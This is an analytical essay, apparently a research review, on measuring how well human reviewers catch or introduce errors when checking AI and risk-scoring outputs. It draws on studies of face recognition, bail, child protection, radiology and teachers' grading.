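Under a rule like VioGén's, which lets officers raise a risk level but never lower it, officers can only correct false negatives and create false positives. Suppose they rightly raise 40 cases and needlessly raise 200. The total number of errors rises by 160. But if a needless alarm does a tenth as much harm as a missed attack, they have prevented 40 units of harm and caused 20. They break even if a needless alarm does a fifth as much harm. An experiment cannot determine this ratio, because someone has to decide how many needless patrols are worth one attack prevented.

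### Telling errors apart, and how readily to act

Reviewers can raise *h* without becoming more skilled if they override more often, but this also raises *f*. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate skill from readiness to act, and first applied it to tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to reviewers by treating an error in the output as the signal. The paper counts unfair outputs as errors, which requires an investigator to choose a standard of fairness before marking any output right or wrong.

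The theory assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each output is. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If *d′* is zero, right and wrong outputs look the same to her. Her response threshold is how suspicious an output must look before she overrides it.

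If the impressions in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, an investigator can calculate *d′* from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The first office has a *d′* of about 2.3. For the office that overrides at random, *h* equals *f*, so *d′* is zero. The acceptance rate did not show this difference between the offices.

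The best threshold for overriding depends on how common errors are. At an error rate of 5 per cent, there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one. If overriding a right output and accepting a wrong one are equally harmful, a reviewer should override only on evidence more than 19 times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. The first office overrides on evidence only about 8 times as common, which still leaves an output more likely right than wrong. With the same *d′* and the stricter threshold, it would correct fewer errors (45 per cent) but spoil far fewer right outputs (0.8 per cent). Its final error rate would fall to 3.5 per cent, and its acceptance rate would rise to 97 per cent.

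A reviewer who is judging the case herself should also take the system's report into account. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) both model a person aided by a system that sounds an alarm or stays silent. The best strategy uses two thresholds, so that the person needs less evidence of danger after an alarm than after silence. Some deference to a good system is therefore sensible, and to demonstrate automation bias, a researcher has to show that reviewers defer more than the best strategy calls for.

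Sensitivity also varies with the information available to the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the cues that could reveal a problem are available in time and whether the person can notice them. A highly skilled officer has a *d′* near zero if everything she can see is the same whether the output is right or wrong.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured these quantities for face recognition. They took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and picked pairs of photographs of different people that each algorithm would wrongly accept as a match. They mixed in some true matches and asked 801 untrained volunteers whether each pair showed the same person. The volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided.

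The volunteers' *d′* was 1.81 on false matches that an algorithm makes only at its laxest settings, and 1.24 on those it still makes at much stricter settings. They accepted 8.5 per cent of the easier false matches and 21 per cent of the harder ones. They also rejected about a third of the true matches, though this figure includes answers of "I am not sure", which the researchers counted as rejections.

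These results weaken the assumption that *h* and *f* stay the same as a system improves. A stricter setting removes the errors that people can easily see and leaves the ones that both people and the algorithm get wrong. On the hardest pairs, *d′* also varied by algorithm, from 1.06 to 1.44, so a buyer who compares only the algorithms' accuracy could choose the one whose mistakes are harder to catch.

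With the volunteers' rates, the formula gives a break-even point of 27 to 29 per cent. Their review would add errors unless more than about that share of the reported matches were false. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for everyday use, because the researchers chose the true matches with the lowest similarity scores, and a border guard would see many easier ones. It may also be worth sending several honest travellers for a second check at a border to stop one impostor.

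### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Edakoth and colleagues knew who was in each photograph. A court or a welfare office usually has no such record of the correct answers, and its own decisions prevent it from getting one. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial or be arrested again only if the judge releases him. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it affects any organisation that screens people in or out. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of child welfare, where the agency learns some outcomes only for the families it investigates.

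Review is hard to study because overrides in one direction leave no usable record of whether they were right. If a risk score supports release and the judge jails the defendant, the court's files will look the same whether she corrected an error or made one. If the score supports jail and she releases him, her mistakes appear in the files as new arrests. A count of her mistakes based on known outcomes therefore leaves out everyone she jailed unnecessarily.

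Researchers cannot safely fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants resemble released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed a defendant over something she saw in court that no database contains. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that in such cases the data give only a range of possible answers, unless the researcher adds assumptions about the missing outcomes.

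*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a proposal to treat a case as a true negative if many decision-makers consistently rejected it. This assumption may be reasonable for training a model, but using it to judge the reviewers is circular, because rejections caused by a prejudice they all share would be counted as correct.

Decisions can also change the outcome, as when a police guard prevents an attack.

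### Planting errors

The most direct way to get an answer key is to plant known errors among ordinary outputs. The share that reviewers catch gives *h*. To measure *f*, the investigator also needs outputs she knows are correct. She must remove the planted errors before they affect anyone.

Planting errors to test reviewers can give misleading results, because reviewers may catch planted errors more easily than the system's own. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) explains why and proposes a way to measure the problem. Suppose that half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The system errs on 1 per cent of the easy cases and 9 per cent of the hard ones, or 5 per cent overall. The reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors in easy cases and 70 per cent in hard ones. Because most of the system's errors are in hard cases, the reviewer misses 64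 per cent of the system's errors overall, and 3.2 per cent of all cases end in an uncaught error. If the investigator planted errors evenly across easy and hard cases, the reviewer would miss only 40 per cent of them, which would give an estimate of 2 per cent.

Ghanem's measure divides the miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on independently planted ones. Here it is 64/40, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean the system's own errors are no harder for this reviewer to catch than planted ones. He notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check, so the ratio can depend on the order of work as well as the cases. Calculating it requires a sample of the system's real errors identified by other means, which is often the hard part.

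Planting errors may also change how people work. In the face study, nine of the twelve pairs that each volunteer saw showed different people, and Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made volunteers more inclined to answer "different". A reviewer who meets a planted mistake every few minutes also has more reason to stay alert than one who meets a real mistake once a month. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) write in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Such experiments can show whether people are able to catch an error under given conditions, but they don't measure how often people do so in their ordinary work.

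### Letting chance decide who sees a score

A randomised trial can use real cases and avoid part of the hidden-outcome problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues studied a judge who decided whether arrested people could go free on a signature or had to deposit cash bail. An instrument called the Public Safety Assessment turned a person's age and criminal history into risk scores, and a fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

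We can calculate the difference in a judge's error rates with and without a recommendation, even though nobody knows how many people she needlessly asked for bail. The two groups of cases are alike on average, so the same share of people in each would have behaved well if released without bail. Suppose that among 1,000 cases without a recommendation, the judge releases 700 people without bail, of whom 600 behave well and 100 reoffend. Among 1,000 cases with a recommendation, she releases 720, of whom 630 behave well and 90 reoffend. With recommendations, she wrongly releases 10 fewer people. She also releases 30 more people who behave well, so she must needlessly ask 30 fewer for bail. In total, she makes 40 fewer errors.

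This method works only if the recommendation affects people's behaviour through the judge's decision alone, so the arrested person must not know whether the judge saw it. It would also fail if the judge learned a rule from the recommendations and applied it in cases where she saw no recommendation. The method counts demanding bail as an error if the person would have behaved without it, and counts release without bail as an error if the person would then misbehave, even if bail would not have prevented the misbehaviour.

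In the trial's interim data, covering 1,891 cases, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when she had not seen it and about 76 per cent when she had. Despite the higher agreement, her error rate did not change significantly.

That comparison establishes whether the score helps the judge, but the trial could not directly test whether the judge improves on the score, because it had no group in which decisions followed the score alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only the best and worst values that the missing outcomes allowed. Even so, the recommendations alone did significantly worse than the judge, with or without the score, at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. Following them would have meant demanding bail from more people who did not need it. This is some evidence that a reviewer improved on a machine,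 at least if a needless bail demand counts as much as a wrongful release.

When many judges share the work, cases often reach them more or less by chance, and researchers can also use this to measure review. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes how earlier studies of bail did so. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict colleague would have jailed, and their behaviour after release shows what researchers cannot learn from the strict judge's cases alone. But even the most lenient judge jails some people, so researchers still cannot observe how people whom every judge would jail would behave if released. Judges may differ in skill as well as leniency, which makes it harder to know what a comparison between them measures.

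### Learning from an accident

Researchers can sometimes measure review using errors that arise while a system is in use. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. A fault in the live database made the tool read some of the information as zero, so some families received the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what each score should have been and compared the staff's decisions in cases where the original and corrected scores agreed with those where they differed.

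The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where ignoring it required a supervisor's approval. This evidence is unusually good in one respect, because the calls were real and nobody had designed the errors to be easy or hard to spot.

But the researchers did not choose the size or kind of error either. Most scores were right or nearly right, so the study provides little evidence of how staff would react to a wildly wrong one. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from what the tool should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to what will happen to a child, and a miscalculated one can be closer to the truth by chance. The study shows that staff had information that was missing from the faulty score and acted on it. It can't be used to estimate *h* and *f* in the formula, because that would require knowing which families really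 needed an investigation.

### Better than the person, or better than both

Many experiments compare people who use AI with people who work without it. This comparison suits a hospital that would never let the AI decide alone, but it cannot show whether reviewers improve on the AI's decisions. If the AI alone is right 90 per cent of the time, a person alone 70 per cent and the two together 80 per cent, the person does better with the AI's help, but the decisions are less accurate than if the AI had made them alone.

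In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call a gain over the person alone "augmentation" and a gain over the better of the person and the AI "synergy". They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person, the AI and the combination. They report differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second gap was slightly larger in decision tasks (*g* = −0.27), which were about 85 per cent of the results.

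The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss found both patterns with the same interface. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

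These averages are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments predate most of today's systems and differed widely in tasks and participants. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the loss was not detectable when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

A successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covered only generative AI and found almost the same pattern in a nearly separate set of studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments).

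The second comparison rests on far less evidence, since only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, while 451 compared people with and without it. The results also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they do not give an error rate for any particular office. AI agents searched for and selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

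Medicine has had few such tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies up to June 2025 and could combine only two to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy. The combined estimate was that clinicians using a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is compatible with almost any effect. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than it did.

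## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs and reject right ones

Vaccaro and colleagues' averages show that people often make a good system's decisions worse, but not how individual reviewers go wrong. A reviewer may accept a wrong output because she trusts the system, because she saw its answer before forming her own, because she has stopped checking, or because nothing she can see reveals the error. The record of her decision looks the same in every case. To distinguish these causes, researchers deliberately show people a wrong output and change one thing about how it is presented.

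### Trust in the source

If people accept errors because they trust machines, they should accept the same error more often when it is attributed to a machine than to a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. The survey randomly attributed the mark to either another teacher or an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

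Goulas and colleagues also randomized the direction of the error. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved a 2. A list next to the work showed the teacher which answers were correct. They measured the distance between each teacher's mark and the deserved one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three marks off in either version.

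Teachers who saw a harsh mark from a colleague ended up 1.39 marks off on average, and those who saw the same mark from an AI system ended up 1.59 marks off, a difference of 0.20 marks, or 14 per cent. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 marks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Their headline result, that the error was 22 per cent larger under the AI label, is based on this adjusted estimate.

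With lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. Teachers were 1.93 marks out when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 when it was labelled as an AI system's. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, writes that teachers corrected the generous marks equally well in both groups. But both groups did badly, ending up further from the deserved mark than the teachers who saw harsh marks. The estimate of the label's effect on lenient marks is imprecise, and on its own it does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed harsh and lenient marks together, the label mattered significantly more for the harsh ones.

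The reason for the label's effect is less clear. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness in an AI system as competence. The teachers had rated the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities, and a statistical analysis attributed about 73 per cent of the label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability. But teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that result. They also gave these ratings after entering their own mark, so some may have been justifying that mark. The experiment shows that the label changed behaviour, but its evidence that trust was the reason is much weaker. As Megalokonomou told Dolan, the teachers' distrust of AI did not make them more vigilant.

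The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated themselves good with technology. A school might have picked some of these teachers to check its AI system. But the differences between groups are uncertain, and the researchers advise caution. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

### Anchoring on an answer already given

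Teachers also stayed too close to a colleague's harsh mark of 5. Their average error was 1.39 marks, nearly half of what it would have been if they had all left the 5 unchanged, even though they had a list showing four right answers out of five. One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number they are given and don't adjust far enough from it. But Goulas and colleagues had no group that marked the work without a suggested mark, so some of the error may come from teachers who are strict anyway.

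Anchoring also occurs without AI. In an experiment that The Transmitter recounts, researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. An organisation therefore learns little by asking its reviewers whether an AI output influenced them.

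Some review screens make it easy for reviewers to decide without forming their own opinion. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, the screen has one button to validate the system's assessment and another to modify it, so officials do not explicitly give their own. The paper suggests that the system's answer then acts as an anchor. Officials agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, though that rate alone cannot show that anchoring is the cause. Better evidence comes from a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it first.

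Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, examined how far experience protects a reviewer from automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

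When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 per cent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent. Even the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of these images. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced readers were less confident in their ratings, which may be why they deferred to the AI so readily.

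The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how they use a real product. These figures also compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have rated the images without a suggestion.

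*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did make that comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63 per cent of readings without AI, but in only 23 per cent with it. The rate fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so a larger study may find that the AI's mistakes sway very experienced readers too.

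Experience protected these radiologists but not the estate agents, possibly because a radiologist can see from a scan that an artery is normal, while an agent can't determine a house's price just by inspecting it. If so, experience helps when it lets the reviewer reach an answer without using the output.

### What counts as automation bias

Learning about AI's weaknesses might help doctors catch more of its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025, with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course in using AI critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, an older language model. Half the doctors got the model's own suggestions, which were free of errors. For the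 other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of each group consulted the model.

Three doctors scored the answers, including the evidence each participant gave for and against a diagnosis, without knowing who had received which suggestions. The average score was 84.9 per cent with sound suggestions and 73.3 per cent with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. On a separate score for the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points. According to the trial registration on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one none. Only three of the six cases contained a planted error, so the loss in those three was probably about twice these averages.

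Qazi and colleagues attributed the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source might cause the same loss. A doctor who reads a plausible but wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also fail to reject it.

The trial cannot answer these questions, because every wrong suggestion was attributed to ChatGPT. It also had no group of doctors working without suggestions. The comparison group received correct ones, so the 14-point difference combines any harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 73 per cent on these cases, the flawed set of suggestions did not lower their average score.

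Part of the dispute is about what "automation bias" means. Dratsch and colleagues define it as a propensity to favour suggestions from automated systems. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the person must disregard information that contradicts the suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology trainees, used a much looser test, counting any answer that matched a wrong AI suggestion as automation bias.

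The measured amount of automation bias can change severalfold depending on how it is defined. Suppose that 30 of 100 doctors working alone give the same wrong answer to a difficult case. If a colleague suggests that answer, 40 give it, and if an AI system suggests it, 45 do. Under the loosest definition, all 45 are cases of automation bias, but 30 of those doctors would probably have made the mistake anyway. The AI's advice added 15 errors, and a colleague's advice would have added 10 of them, so only 5 are due to the source being a machine.

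To settle the argument, researchers would therefore have to show doctors the same wrong diagnosis, randomly labeled as an AI system's or a colleague's, and give a third group no suggestion. They should do the same with correct diagnoses, because the AI label may do more good than harm if it makes doctors keep right answers more often as well as wrong ones.

Goulas and colleagues compared suggestions from a colleague with suggestions from a machine, but only for marking schoolwork. Their results give Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu a good deal of support, since teachers left much of the error in place whoever had made it. But teachers corrected harsh marks somewhat less when the marks were labelled as AI-generated, and wrong information alone cannot explain that difference. Every teacher saw a suggested mark and every suggestion was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how teachers mark without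 advice or how they respond to correct advice. The teachers' task also had a list of right and wrong answers, which a difficult diagnosis does not have.

A hospital deciding whether to install an AI system needs to know the total effect of the system's errors. The source of a wrong suggestion matters more when the hospital decides what to teach its doctors. If a colleague's wrong suggestion does nearly as much damage as the system's, a course about the weaknesses of AI addresses only a small part of the problem.

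### When errors are rare

A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct outputs has good reason to expect another. If she spends ten minutes on each output and 5 per cent are wrong, she encounters an error about once every three hours. At 0.5 per cent, she encounters one about every 33 hours of checking, which is most of a working week. She may come to see the checking as wasted effort, especially if nobody tells her about the errors she missed.

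Psychologists first studied this problem in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites the psychologist Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to make an effort to find other information. It also mentions a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Some patients received drugs they did not need. The study is closer to ordinary work than a set of test cases, but it doesn't show whether the clinicians had stopped checking the recordings or had checked them and agreed with the computer.

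As errors become rarer, a reviewer should require stronger evidence before overriding an output, so a lower correction rate does not prove that she has become careless. But if her attention has slipped, she becomes worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, so she misses more errors without as large a drop in false overrides. An experiment to distinguish these explanations would have to vary how often the system is wrong and measure both the correction rate and the false override rate.

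The experiments on teachers and doctors did not do this, and their errors were frequent. Every mark that Goulas and colleagues showed was wrong, as were half of the suggestions in one group of Qazi's trial and 30 per cent of the later suggestions in the mammography experiment. Like other tests with planted errors, these studies may therefore overestimate how many errors people catch in daily work. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which hints that a run of correct outputs could make reviewers less careful, but ten is few compared with months of sound outputs.

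In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read screening mammograms selected so that half came from women with cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. They read the images without AI and, after at least six weeks, with it. The researchers also had the assessments that radiologists had originally made of the same images in routine screening. This design can show whether readers behave differently when cancer is common, but it does not directly test what happens when the AI is seldom wrong, because a reader can see many cancers and few AI errors, or the reverse. The case for falling vigilance in AI review therefore rests more on older research and plausible reasoning than on a direct test.

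### Errors that are hard to see

Attentive reviewers miss some errors even when they have no particular trust in the machine. The volunteers in the face recognition study by Edakoth and colleagues never saw the algorithm's decision, so they could not defer to it or anchor on it. They still missed many false matches, especially those that remain under strict settings.

A face recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. False matches that pass a high threshold are pairs the algorithm scores as extremely similar, and people often find them similar too. The researchers sorted the false matches into three bands by how strict a threshold they passed. The volunteers' sensitivity in the middle band was 1.70, within the margin of error of the figure for the laxest band, and most of the decline came in the strictest band.

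Edakoth and colleagues' figures show that the share of false matches volunteers caught fell from about 91 to 79 per cent at the strictest settings. They write in their discussion that detection rates dropped by more than half, but it was the share of false matches missed that more than doubled.

A stricter threshold still makes the algorithm and its reviewers, taken together, safer against impostors. Suppose an algorithm compares a million pairs of different people. If it falsely matches one pair in 1,000, it reports about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who performed like the volunteers would miss roughly 90. If it falsely matches one in 100,000, it reports about ten, and they would miss roughly two. Reviewers would probably miss fewer in practice, because the researchers picked the most similar pairs in each band and had untrained people judge them. But under the stricter threshold,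 reviewers catch only about eight errors instead of about 910, and they still reject some true matches.

A border guard usually knows what the algorithm decided, so trust and anchoring could add to the difficulty of judging the faces, but the study did not measure by how much.

### Changing right answers

Reviewers also replace correct outputs with wrong ones or make rough estimates worse. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) studied this with 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them students. The participants predicted how American school pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test, using nine facts about each pupil, such as family socio-economic status and favourite subject. For each set of five pupils, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or another person. The researchers told participants that both sources were wrong by 15 to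 20 percentile ranks on average, and chose human estimates that were all within two ranks of the model's.

One group had to submit the estimate as it stood, while the other could change it. The first group chose the model 66 per cent of the time, and the second chose it 7 percentage points more often. The paper's title refers to this increase in uptake, which here means that people chose a model over another person, not over their own judgment. Those who could change the estimates were also more confident in their predictions, with an average rating of 48 out of 100 against 41.

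The participants' confidence was misplaced because their changes made the predictions less accurate overall. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes. In their Oxford Law Blogs summary, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed to act as an emergency brake.

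The task may explain this result better than carelessness does. The participants saw the same nine facts the model had used. If the model was badly wrong about a pupil, the pupil had probably done much better or worse than others with a similar profile, and nothing on the screen would have shown this. If a pupil with the usual signs of success did badly, the profile would have misled both the model and the participant. The staff on the Allegheny County hotline were better able to catch errors because they knew things about a family that the faulty score left out. A reviewer with no information beyond what the system used can seldom improve on a good model, and each change she makes is more likely to do harm.

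The experiment also bears on the dispute over automation bias. Participants followed the model's estimates more closely than almost identical estimates from another person. They chose which source they wanted, but the researchers gave them the other one 40 per cent of the time, so whose estimates they saw was partly random. This is a second case in which people deferred more to advice because it was attributed to a machine, though the participants were mostly students with no special expertise in the task.

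People can also give a good output too little weight. An interview from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone. They could have matched it by adopting its answer, so they must have given its estimate too little weight.

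Some researchers blame algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than a person's. Medical Economics reports that about 75 per cent of studies on the subject have found it and that it is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. Yet Sele and Chugunova's participants preferred the algorithm, and the Greek teachers, who said they distrusted AI, deferred to its harsh marks. People's stated views of algorithms in general seem to be a poor guide to how they will treat a particular output.

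The same reviewer can both defer to AI too much and override it needlessly. If she cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, she will accept some bad ones and change some good ones, whatever her attitude to AI.

### Stronger models and the people who use them

If people cannot recognise good work, a better model may not lead to better decisions. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, reports a trial at Yale that seems to show this. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report or interpreting a statistical test. Merali randomly assigned each of them one of 13 language models or no model. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. For the written and analytical tasks, Merali also had the models' unaided answers graded.

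On these tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52, and people with a model averaged 4.34. The weakest models scored between about 3.3 and 3.7 on their own, so people improved on them. The strongest scored above 6 on their own, but people using them still averaged about 4.35. The models' own grades rose by about half a point with every tenfold increase in training compute, while the grades of people using them did not rise. Merali concludes that participants "actively degrade" the best models' work.

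The trial does not quite establish that, because the participants were not reviewing finished answers. They worked with a chatbot from the start, and on average they rated their use of it at 3.59 out of 5. Some may have asked it only for an outline or left out part of the task, in which case they never obtained the model's best answer and could not have made it worse. To test review, a researcher would have to give each person the model's complete report and record every change.

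Still, the participants had a strong incentive to do better, since a grade of 5 or more raised their pay from 15 to 30 dollars. Somebody with one of the best models could usually have earned this by giving it the whole task and submitting its answer unchanged. Either they did not think of this or they could not tell that the model's answer was better than their own. Each year of progress in the models did cut the time per task by about 8 per cent.

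Doctors have similarly left a model's abilities unused. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked on up to six written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. These doctors, too, could consult a model as they liked and did not have to check a finished diagnosis.

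People do not always cancel out the gains from better models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, reports a trial in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in a model's training computation raised the grades of the translators' finished work by 0.18 standard deviations, and they also worked faster. A translator can compare each sentence with the original, which may make it easier to see when to keep the model's version, while a consultant revising a report has no such original.

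## What officials did with risk scores and automated findings

Unlike a translator, an official who receives a risk score has no original to check it against, because the score predicts something that has not happened yet. But she may have information the system lacks, such as what a caller told her an hour ago or what a defendant's sister promised in court. Studies of real decisions in child protection, courts, policing and lending give some idea of how much this information helps.

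### The hotline in Allegheny County

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can depart from their risk-scoring tool in either direction, but one direction takes more effort. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), a screener reads the allegation, looks the family up in a county database of earlier cases, court records and other contacts with public services, and then runs the tool. The tool predicts how likely each child is to end up in foster care within two years and shows the screener the highest score in the household.

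For most calls, the screener sees a risk score from 1 to 20 and decides for herself whether to order an investigation. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, she sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The default is then an investigation, and she needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without one. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, a low-risk notice recommends closing the call, but she can order an investigation without approval. Screeners did not find out what later happened to a family, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

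The tool's first version also predicted whether somebody would report the family again. It displayed the higher of the two scores, so a screener who saw 16 could not tell which event the number referred to. The county later dropped the prediction of new reports. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's human services department, explains that a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

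Staff were using this first version when the database fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff compensated best for scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. When scores were too high, staff clearly compensated only at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66 per cent of all families with a high-risk flag but 57 per cent of those flagged only because of the fault.

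Investigators' later decisions support the staff's choices. Investigators do not see the score, and after visiting a family they decide whether to open a case and offer services. In the 11-to-15 group, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

The staff may have corrected the errors without noticing any of them. A screener who reads in the database that a family has a long and worrying history will lean towards an investigation whether the tool shows 12 or 18, so she corrects the error by forming her own view. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access to the original records was a key reason for the result. They also point out that the staff had learned the job before the tool existed, and they wonder whether people who start work with the tool would do as well.

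The recalculated scores may be misleading because some of the tool's inputs changed with the case itself, for instance when staff identified a different person as the perpetrator. If investigations tended to turn up facts that raised the recalculated score, investigated families' first scores would look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have affected the scores much less than the fault did.

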